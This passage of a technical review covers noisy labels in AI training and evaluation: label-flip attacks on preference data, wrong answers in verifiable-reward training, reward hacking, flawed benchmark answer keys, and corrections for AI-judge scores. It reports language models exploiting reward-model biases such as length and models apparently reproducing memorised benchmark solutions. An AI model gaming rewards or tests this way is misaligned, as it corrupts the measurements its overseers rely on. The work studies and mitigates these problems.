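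None of these losses suits label flips that an attacker has chosen for their effect. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove or downweight the pairs that most influence training. They prove limits on the remaining damage for a simplified form of DPO. However, some of the most influential pairs may be informative ones that the attacker did not flip.

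### When the flip rate varies

A judge is more likely to make a mistake when comparing two long proofs than when one response ignores the question. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore gives each comparison its own flip probability in the loss, whereas conservative DPO uses one rate for all comparisons. These individual probabilities are difficult to estimate.

SelectiveRM, the method in Pan and colleagues' paper on optimal transport, avoids estimating them by leaving out suspicious examples:

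1. Convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. Calculate the cost of matching each labelled example with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is high if the texts differ or the label doesn't fit the predicted score.
3. Find the cheapest set of matches that covers a fixed share of the examples, equal to one minus the estimated noise rate.
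4. Train on the matched examples, then repeat.

Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with 15 existing corrections on three datasets. They treated the recorded labels as correct, flipped 20% of those used for training and left the test labels alone. The table gives R², the share of variation in the test labels that each reward model explained:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
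|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| CSGN (models how each label arose) | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| ILDE (estimates a label distribution per example) | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Methods that let the noise vary between examples generally did better than a single correction for each class. But the flips in this experiment seem to have depended only on the class, as forward correction assumes. Some of the newer methods' advantage must therefore come from something else, such as less memorisation by the reward model.

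The gains were smaller when Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B. Another AI system judged its responses to 2,000 harmful prompts and rated 72.7% safe with ordinary reward training and 74.5% with SelectiveRM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate test of toxic requests, the rate of safe responses rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

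CleanRM uses a small set of trusted labels, from experts or repeated annotation, to correct noisy ones. A network estimates two error rates for each response: the chance that a good response was marked bad and the chance that a bad one was marked good. It adjusts these rates until the corrected labels, together with their texts, resemble the trusted set. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss that uses each response's rates. Pan and colleagues report that CleanRM did better than the other methods they tested.

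They argue that some trusted labels are necessary because you generally can't tell from noisy labels alone how error rates vary. I find this convincing, since the 60–40 example has the same ambiguity. But using trusted labels means resolving the ambiguity with the experts' judgement, and where the experts' tastes differ from the users', the correction will move the reward model away from what the users prefer.

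### Experiments with corrupted ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues measured how much noise their rating-based method could tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, which has 8,677 training comparisons, after replacing some of the ratings with random choices from all seven levels. One in seven replacements leaves the rating unchanged, and only three in seven reverse a preference. Replacing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses about 11% of the preferences.

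| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The drop at 25% may not mean much. In another test, ratings were moved up or down by one level, which changes the strength of a preference but can't reverse it. RewardBench scores then varied between 0.808 and 0.846 with no clear trend, and the highest score came from moving every rating. Scores can therefore differ by four points without much damage to the model. The decline at 50% and above is clearer and appears on both benchmarks.

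The results fit the detector theory fairly well. Replacing half of the ratings at random halves the signal, so the data should be about as informative as a quarter as many clean comparisons, and the reward model should still learn something, as it did. However, the experiment used a loss based on seven levels, and a Bradley–Terry model might respond differently. Random replacement also doesn't reproduce the biases that more data can't fix.

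### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program gives 1 to each attempt that matches the recorded answer and 0 to the others, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The common algorithm GRPO weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts match, each success has a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

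If the recorded answer is wrong, correct attempts receive no reward. When no attempt matches the recorded answer, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When some attempts match, training reinforces the mistake. The damage therefore depends on whether the model tends to produce that particular wrong answer.

When a problem's recorded answer is wrong, every attempt is also graded against that same wrong answer, so more attempts don't help. By contrast, if a faulty checker reversed 40% of rewards at random, correct attempts would still earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so enough attempts would reveal the difference.

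In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Shao and colleagues had built the "wrong" dataset from answers by the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised a correct answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset using AI models, a checking program and manual review of samples, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

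Training the same model on these wrong answers gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. It did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. During training, the model received about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong answers as from correct ones, because they were mistakes it already tended to make. The drop in scores grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%, and Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe.

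Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reach a more reassuring conclusion from tests of Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. With up to 30% of the training answers wrong, most of the seven combinations of model and subject did about as well as with correct answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse starting at 50%.

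| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models for mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Several Qwen and Llama models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training problems | Not limited to problems the model sometimes solves | 2,048 that the model solves in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Wrong answers | The model's own mistakes, rechecked | The model's most common wrong answer |
| Test score | One answer per problem | Average of 16 sampled answers |

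The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict, because both papers test Qwen on mathematics. The kind of wrong answer doesn't explain it either. Rahman and colleagues use the model's most common mistakes, which should be the easiest to reinforce and so at least as harmful as Zhu and Kang's wrong answers. But some of the answers Rahman and colleagues treated as wrong may have been correct. If the share were the same as Zhu and Kang found, a nominal noise rate of 30% would be about 25%, which would narrow the gap slightly.

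Problem selection is a more likely explanation. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model could sometimes solve, so every correct label rewarded a solution within its reach. Without that filter, many correct labels would provide no signal because the model never solves those problems, while wrong answers copied from its own mistakes would be easy to match. The share of misleading rewards would then be higher than the share of wrong labels. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

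The papers also describe similar drops in score differently. Zhu and Kang treat a drop of one or two points as damage, while Rahman and colleagues might call it "close" to clean training. A drop of 1.5 points is hard to distinguish from chance, because the largest test has only 500 problems and each year's AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30. The steady decline at higher noise levels is better evidence that noise lowers scores.

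Qwen's tolerance of wrong answers probably comes from ability it had before this training. In a separate experiment by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 30 points on a standard mathematics test after training on only eight problems. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn out existing ability. Llama soon matched the recorded answers, right or wrong, often with reasoning that didn't support them. After further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions, a Llama model could learn from data in which 70% of the answers were wrong.

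Real errors can harm large models too. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This shows that errors made by people can do as much harm as artificial ones, though it doesn't settle what happens at a 30% error rate.

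Better algorithms didn't make up for the wrong answers. With half of the mathematics answers wrong, five alternatives to GRPO all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers. One of them corrects for known error rates, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates. But it assumes that errors affect attempts independently, whereas a wrong recorded answer affects every attempt at that problem. Correcting the answers is therefore the safer choice. If that is too expensive, a developer should at least compare the result with a run that rewards only the format, to check whether the model is learning anything from the answers.

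### When training seeks out the errors

A language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's mistakes change the responses it scores, which researchers call reward hacking. In contrast, a detector's mistakes don't normally change the traffic it monitors unless attackers adapt to them.

Random errors in a reward model's scores are enough to make the highest-scoring response overrated, and the overrating grows as training searches harder for a high score. Suppose all the responses are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will be overrated by about 1.8 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2.

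Biases are worse because the language model can exploit them repeatedly. A reward model that adds a point for every 200 extra words may rank test pairs almost perfectly if the responses in each pair have similar lengths. During reinforcement learning, the language model can then raise its score just by writing longer answers. High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model will work well in training, just as a detector can have a good pooled score and still fail on a rare attack.

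In an extreme case, Rahman and colleagues removed the recorded answers altogether and rewarded each attempt for agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Unanimous agreement earned the full reward, whether or not the answer was right. Majority voting helped only the models specialised in mathematics. Rewarding a model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting.

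Developers usually limit the search by penalising the language model for moving far from its starting point, or by stopping early. Pan and colleagues did both, training for only 20 steps. Another approach is to make the reward model less certain. Duan and colleagues build each score from a few factors and treat those factors as uncertain, to discourage reliance on superficial cues. They report less reward hacking, though a factor such as length would remain if it predicted the judges' choices.

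Collecting new labels is probably the most direct remedy, because the original comparisons become less representative as training changes the model's responses. People should compare fresh responses, including some with very high scores, since these are the most likely to be overrated. They also need to compare a random sample, for the same reason that security analysts need to read some flows that raised no alarm.

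### Rare topics and minority views

The two possible labels in a comparison are usually balanced, since the order of the responses is arbitrary. Imbalance comes from the prompts, the judges and the kinds of failure. Suppose 200 of 100,000 comparisons concern drug doses, and judges without medical training get 40% of them wrong. Those 80 errors are 0.08% of the dataset. A random audit of 1,000 comparisons would include about two on doses, so the audit should sample such topics separately.

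Weighting these comparisons more heavily would also amplify the 80 wrong labels, just as heavier weighting amplifies false attack labels. Having experts relabel all 200 would be cheap and would help more.

Filters pose a similar danger to minority views. SelectiveRM leaves out labels that conflict with those on similar texts. If 900 judges prefer brief answers and 100 consistently prefer thorough ones, a filter that drops 10% of the labels could remove exactly the labels from those 100. The remaining labels would look cleaner and the reward model would predict them better, but it would learn nothing about what the smaller group wanted. Before deleting suspect preferences, a developer should check whether they come disproportionately from particular groups of judges or topics.

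## Checking the answers and judges used to grade AI systems

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. The key may be a list of reference answers or, for programming tasks, a set of tests that a correct program should pass. When nobody can write a key, another AI system often grades the answers. Both keys and AI judges are sometimes wrong, and these errors matter more as models improve.

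Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models never happen to give one of the wrong reference answers. They fail those 50 questions however much they know:

| Questions the model really gets right | Score | Failures | Failures on wrongly keyed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 525 | 50 (10%) |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 50 (34%) |
| 99% | 94.1% | about 60 | 50 (84%) |
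| 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 50 (100%) |

The weakest model's failures are mostly its own mistakes, while those recorded for the model that scores 99% mostly come from errors in the answer key.

Errors in the answer key can also rank models in the wrong order. A model may match a wrong answer in the key because it shares a common misconception, guesses from a short list of options, or saw the published answers in training. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that gets 97% of the correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong answer scores 92.2%. A model that gets only 96% of them right but matches half of the wrong answers scores 93.7%. Near the top of the scale, a lead of a point or two may therefore come from errors in the key.

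### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported bug or feature request from an open-source Python project and asks for a code change. To succeed, the change must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

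OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. The remaining seven had other faults.

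The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a model had trouble solving. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody rechecked the other 362. Even 16% is a lot, because experts had already cleaned the benchmark. OpenAI built it in 2024 by selecting from 1,699 older problems, each reviewed by three experts.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the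 previous six months.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Models may therefore have seen the answers, and correcting the tests wouldn't change that.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed only the flagged tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

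This is closer to an estimate for the whole benchmark than the 59.4% was, but neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed. The engineers also saw only flagged tasks. They formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis, which helps, but including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they call a sound task broken.

Models can also pass broken tasks. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they considered broken. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with other main faults. Some of these may have been lucky guesses or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding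 test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI organised both audits, although the benchmarks rank its models against those of its competitors. The second result has some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set and classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Excluding tasks whose main fault was lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range.

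### FrontierMath and earlier corrections

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right but waited for a human review before changing any scores.

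The final figure was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Since the review covered the whole benchmark, the 42% needs no adjustment for sampling, unlike the SWE-bench figures. It may still exclude errors that neither the AI systems nor the mathematicians noticed. Epoch AI checked its own work, and it discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

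Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed broadly the same. It reports that the leading model scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. If the 19 faulty problems in the old Tier 4 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score there was 62%. A reader of the old scores might have thought that the mathematics was too hard for the models.

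Researchers had already corrected easier benchmarks. MMLU-Redux relabelled part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected fifteen popular benchmarks and found that leading models still made mistakes on elementary word problems. Label errors had hidden those mistakes because developers could attribute the last few failures to wrong answer keys.

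Correcting the key can also reveal large differences between models that had seemed close. Suppose two models make 2 and 20 real mistakes on the 950 sound questions in the example above. With the 50 wrongly keyed questions included, they score 94.8% and 93.0%, but on the sound questions alone, the second model is wrong ten times as often as the first.

### Auditing only the failures

The questions that a strong model fails are a natural place to start an audit, because they include many of those with wrong answer keys. But an audit limited to these questions will miss any wrong key that the model's answer matches, because the model passes that question.

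Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. A model gets 940 of the 950 sound questions right. On the other 50, it gives the correct answer to 30 and the same wrong answer as the key to 20. Its true accuracy is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%, but it scores 940 + 20 = 960, or 96%. Auditors then check every answer marked wrong and correct the 30 wrong keys they find. The score rises to 99%, because the model gains credit for those 30 answers and keeps the 20 points it didn't earn. This partial correction increases the score's error from one percentage point to two.

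The audits above show signs of this. OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified problems to audit based on failures, and the two main faults it found both make tests reject good solutions. In SWE-bench Pro, where the filter covered tests and attempts more broadly, OpenAI also found tests that accept incomplete solutions. SWE-bench Verified probably has lenient tests too, but they would mostly be among the 362 problems that nobody rechecked.

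Selecting questions by one model's failures can also favour that model, because the auditors correct the keys that wrongly mark it down and leave those that wrongly mark down only its competitors. This did little harm in OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI used it to retire the benchmark, and finding that at least 16% of problems were faulty was enough for that decision. Anyone who plans to publish corrected scores should also check a random sample of the questions that models passed. If all 150 questions in such a sample are sound, up to 2% of the passed questions could still have wrong keys, by the rule of thumb from the audits of attack labels.

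### Correcting the scores from an AI judge

For the many tasks with no single right answer, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using a language model to mark answers, either by choosing the better of two or by scoring a single answer. This is much cheaper than human marking, but the judges often disagree with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. As with preference labels, some of that disagreement probably reflects taste rather than error.

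Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In the notation used for attack labels, this judge has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3.

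If a model is right 60% of the time, this judge passes 0.9 × 60% = 54% of all its answers correctly and another 0.3 × 40% = 12% wrongly, for a score of 66%. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true figure:

(0.66 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.3) = 0.60.

The judge overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. It would give a model with 20% accuracy a score of 42%, and one with 95% accuracy a score of 87%. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out only when a model's accuracy is 75%. The judge also shrinks every difference between models by 40%, so a real lead of ten points appears as six.

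In practice, people have to estimate the two rates by marking some answers themselves, which adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers, and people mark a separate random sample of 200, of which 120 are correct. The uncorrected score is 66%, plus or minus 2.9 points, a narrow range that excludes the true value. The corrected score is 60%, plus or minus 9.9 points. This is a wider margin than the team would get by ignoring the judge and using only the 200 human marks, which give 60%, plus or minus 6.8 points.

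Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human marks used alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the model is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer, so newer models may meet it. The result also depends on the task, since GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

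With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots tested, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell two good models apart.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the human marks more efficiently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any problem with many cheap predictions and a few trusted measurements. To estimate a model's accuracy:

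1. Have the judge mark a large set of answers, and take the average.
2. Have people and the judge both mark a smaller random sample of the same model's answers.
3. On the smaller sample, calculate how much higher the judge's average is than the people's.
4. Subtract that difference from the average in step 1.

In the example, the judge passes 66% of the 1,000 answers. On the smaller sample, people pass 120 of 200 answers and the judge passes 132, so the judge's pass rate is too high by 12/200, or 6 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is therefore estimated as 66% − 6% = 60%.

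The method doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity, or any assumption about why the judge makes mistakes. A poor judge makes the interval wider, but the interval stays honest as long as the samples are random and reasonably large. The variance of the estimate is approximately

(variance of the judge's marks)/*N* + (variance of the judge's errors)/*n*,

where *N* is the number of answers marked only by the judge, *n* is the number marked by people too, and an "error" is the judge's mark minus the human one. Since *N* is usually large, most of the uncertainty comes from the second term. The judge helps a lot if its marks are nearly always the same as a person's.

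A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge. It starts with the human average and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's averages on the large and small samples. If λ is 0, it uses only the human marks, and if λ is 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value in the example is about 0.53:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
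| Judge alone | 66% | ±2.9 (misses the true value) |
| 200 human marks alone | 60% | ±6.8 |
| Error-rate correction | 60% | ±9.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.6 |

Without the judge, a team would need about 294 human marks to get the same precision, so the judge's 1,000 marks helped about as much as 94 more human marks would have. Even if the judge marked a million answers, the margin of error would fall only to about 5.3 points.

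In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples, and that for right-or-wrong marks no standard method does better than PPI++ with the best λ. Lee and colleagues still prefer the error-rate correction because it can reuse old human marks. If the 200 marked answers had come from a weaker model that was right only 40% of the time, the judge would have passed 54% of them. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that 14-point excess and put the new model at 52% instead of 60%, while the error-rate correction would still give 60%.

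This advantage exists only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. Lee and colleagues assume it is, because the same judge marks both with the same instructions, but other researchers have found that this assumption can be badly wrong. Having people mark a fresh random sample of the new model's answers avoids both problems, so it is usually a better use of their time.

On leaderboards, earlier results often determine which models are compared next, but most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes influence the choice of pairs.

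### When the judge is less accurate on one model

Comparing two models is harder than scoring one, because a small change in the judge's accuracy can outweigh a real difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example with a fairly good judge, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A new version of a system raises the true score from 63% to 65%. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain would be 1.7 points. But if its sensitivity is three points lower on the new version, perhaps because the answers have an unfamiliar style, the measured score falls by 0.25 points. Grading more answers would only make the team more confident that the system had got worse.

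Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. Two AI judges gave these estimates of its lead, in points:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
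| Judge alone | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate human marks for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In the first two rows, the 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. Correcting with shared error rates made the result worse. That method divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one (1 − *a* − *b*), and a small divisor magnifies any mismatch between the models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the divisor was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, where the judge was barely better than guessing. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide.

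On biology questions, PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. Three of the four PPI++ intervals Fiedler reports exclude the true value, including two from runs with twice as many marked answers. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the two models were almost level, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference. Qwen again led on raw scores, by about four points. The biology result is therefore a bad case, but the mathematics result suggests that raw scores can put the wrong model ahead even when the judge seems reasonable.

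A common worry is that judges favour models from their own family. A judge trained on similar data may rate a related model's style highly, and it may pass that model's wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes. In Fiedler's data, however, the Gemma judge wrongly put the Gemma model behind, so the bias can also go the other way. One pair of models isn't enough to show how common either pattern is. The practical answer is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, which would reveal a bias in either direction. Choosing a judge from an unrelated company is sensible, but Mistral Large was unrelated to both models and also picked the wrong winner.

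Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes judge-based scores report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and say whether the models shared one set of human marks. If the rates are poor or differ clearly between models, the claim should be weaker. It would be wrong to try several corrections and publish only the most favourable one.

A judge's consistency is a poor substitute for these figures. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against using reliability statistics calculated from a judge's own verdicts to measure its ability, because they also depend on which answers it marked. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires trusted labels. To find out whether its decisions depend on how its instructions are worded, testers have to try different wordings. The trusted labels need checking too, since every correction above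 assumes the human marks are correct.

### Before relying on a small difference

Suppose two models score 82% and 80% on 500 programming tasks, and a company wants to know whether the first is really better. Their results divide like this:

| | Second model passes | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model passes** | 380 | 30 |
| **First model fails** | 20 | 70 |

The following procedure would take a few reviewers some days or weeks, depending on the tasks:

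1. **Check whether chance could explain the lead.** Only the 50 tasks on which the results differ affect it. If the models were equally good, the lead on those tasks would vary by about 14 either way, so a lead of 10 could easily be luck. A company that needs to detect a two-point difference should get more tasks before it spends money on an audit.

2. **Write down what counts as a correct answer**, including what the description must specify before a test may require it.

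3. **Review all 50 tasks with different results, and the 70 that both models failed.** The second group matters because an overly strict test may have rejected a good solution from one model and a bad one from the other. Reviewers should see the task and the two solutions without the models' names or the recorded results.

4. **Review a random sample of the 380 tasks that both models passed.** With a fixed reference answer, an error here can't change the lead, because both models gave the same answer and are either both right or both wrong. With tests or an AI judge, it can. If 100 of these tasks turn out to be sound, about 11 faulty ones could still remain, as many as the original lead. The company may have to check them all.

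5. **If an AI judge marked the answers, have people mark a random sample from each model.** Estimate the judge's error rates separately, then use PPI++ with each model's own sample.

6. **Look for signs that a model has seen the answers.** Passing a test that demands an unguessable name, or repeating a wrong reference answer that few people would arrive at, is good evidence of this.

7. **Have someone with no stake in the ranking settle the disputes.** Correct or remove the faulty tasks for every model, mark all the models again, and give the revised benchmark a new version number, so that nobody compares scores from different versions.

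8. **Calculate the lead again, with an interval that allows for the tasks nobody could settle.** If the interval includes zero, report the models as tied.

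## Labelling data for detectors of harmful or deceptive AI behaviour

Developers also run detectors on language models. Some check the user's prompt or the model's reply for harmful content. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that score a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Both kinds need labelled examples of events that are usually rare.

### From a written policy to a label

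A classifier can't learn what is harmful until someone writes down what to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the AI developer Anthropic does this with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted categories in plain language. One version permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying certain chemicals. The training data then come from four steps:

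1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. A second model removes accidental refusals.
3. Other tools translate, paraphrase or disguise the examples, and each new version keeps the original's label.
4. Engineers add a pool of harmless text, which they collect from contractors and not from users.

The label comes from the category, so nobody has to read the text. It will be wrong if the first model wrote something less harmful than requested, or if a paraphrase lost the harmful detail.

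As with network flows, the true class of a text can depend on the labelling policy. For two of its test sets, *PolyGuard* (2025) used GPT-4o to produce two sets of "ground-truth" labels for the prompts, one under each of two existing classifiers' policies. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), detectors trained on the public dataset WildGuard flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, although another dataset, ToxicChat, labels the request harmless. Testing a detector on a dataset whose policy differs from that of its training data therefore partly measures the difference between the policies.

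### Prompt, reply or whole exchange

A malicious prompt often gets a safe reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares labels on prompts with an AI judge's labels on whole exchanges. They agreed on 62.76% of 1,050 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.27. Together with the judge's total of 163 harmful exchanges, these figures imply roughly the following table:

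| | Harmful exchange | Safe exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt labelled malicious** | 156 | 384 | 540 |
| **Prompt labelled benign** | 7 | 503 | 510 |
| **Total** | 163 | 887 | 1,050 |

If an engineer used the prompt labels to train a detector of harmful exchanges, about 71% of the positive labels would be wrong, even though each reasonably describes its prompt. *CourtGuard* (2026) finds a similar problem with WildGuard, which has separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. Many apparent labelling errors arise when researchers combine these three labels into one, as with a reply that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway.

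Labelling whole exchanges causes a problem for a detector that has to stop a reply partway through, because the harmless opening of a harmful exchange is labelled harmful too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train a probe that gives a score after every token, or fragment of text. If the same opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary training pushes its score to 0.5 before anything harmful has appeared. The paper's loss therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe already scores high, so the opening has little influence.

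### Disagreement and error in safety datasets

Two people and the AI judge all gave the same label to 948 of the 1,050 exchanges, or 90%. But one person marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other only 103. A detector that matched the second person's labels perfectly would have a recall of at most 64% (103/161) against the first person's.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons annotators disagree: they misunderstand the task, the policy is vague, or they hold different values. To separate these, they fitted a set of simple rules to each person's labels in DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations with 123 raters each, and compared them with rules fitted to expert labels. Some raters had judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the model's reply. Others marked a reply as unsafe because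 it changed the subject without refusing, a case the policy didn't settle. Clearer instructions would fix the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide whether such replies count as unsafe.

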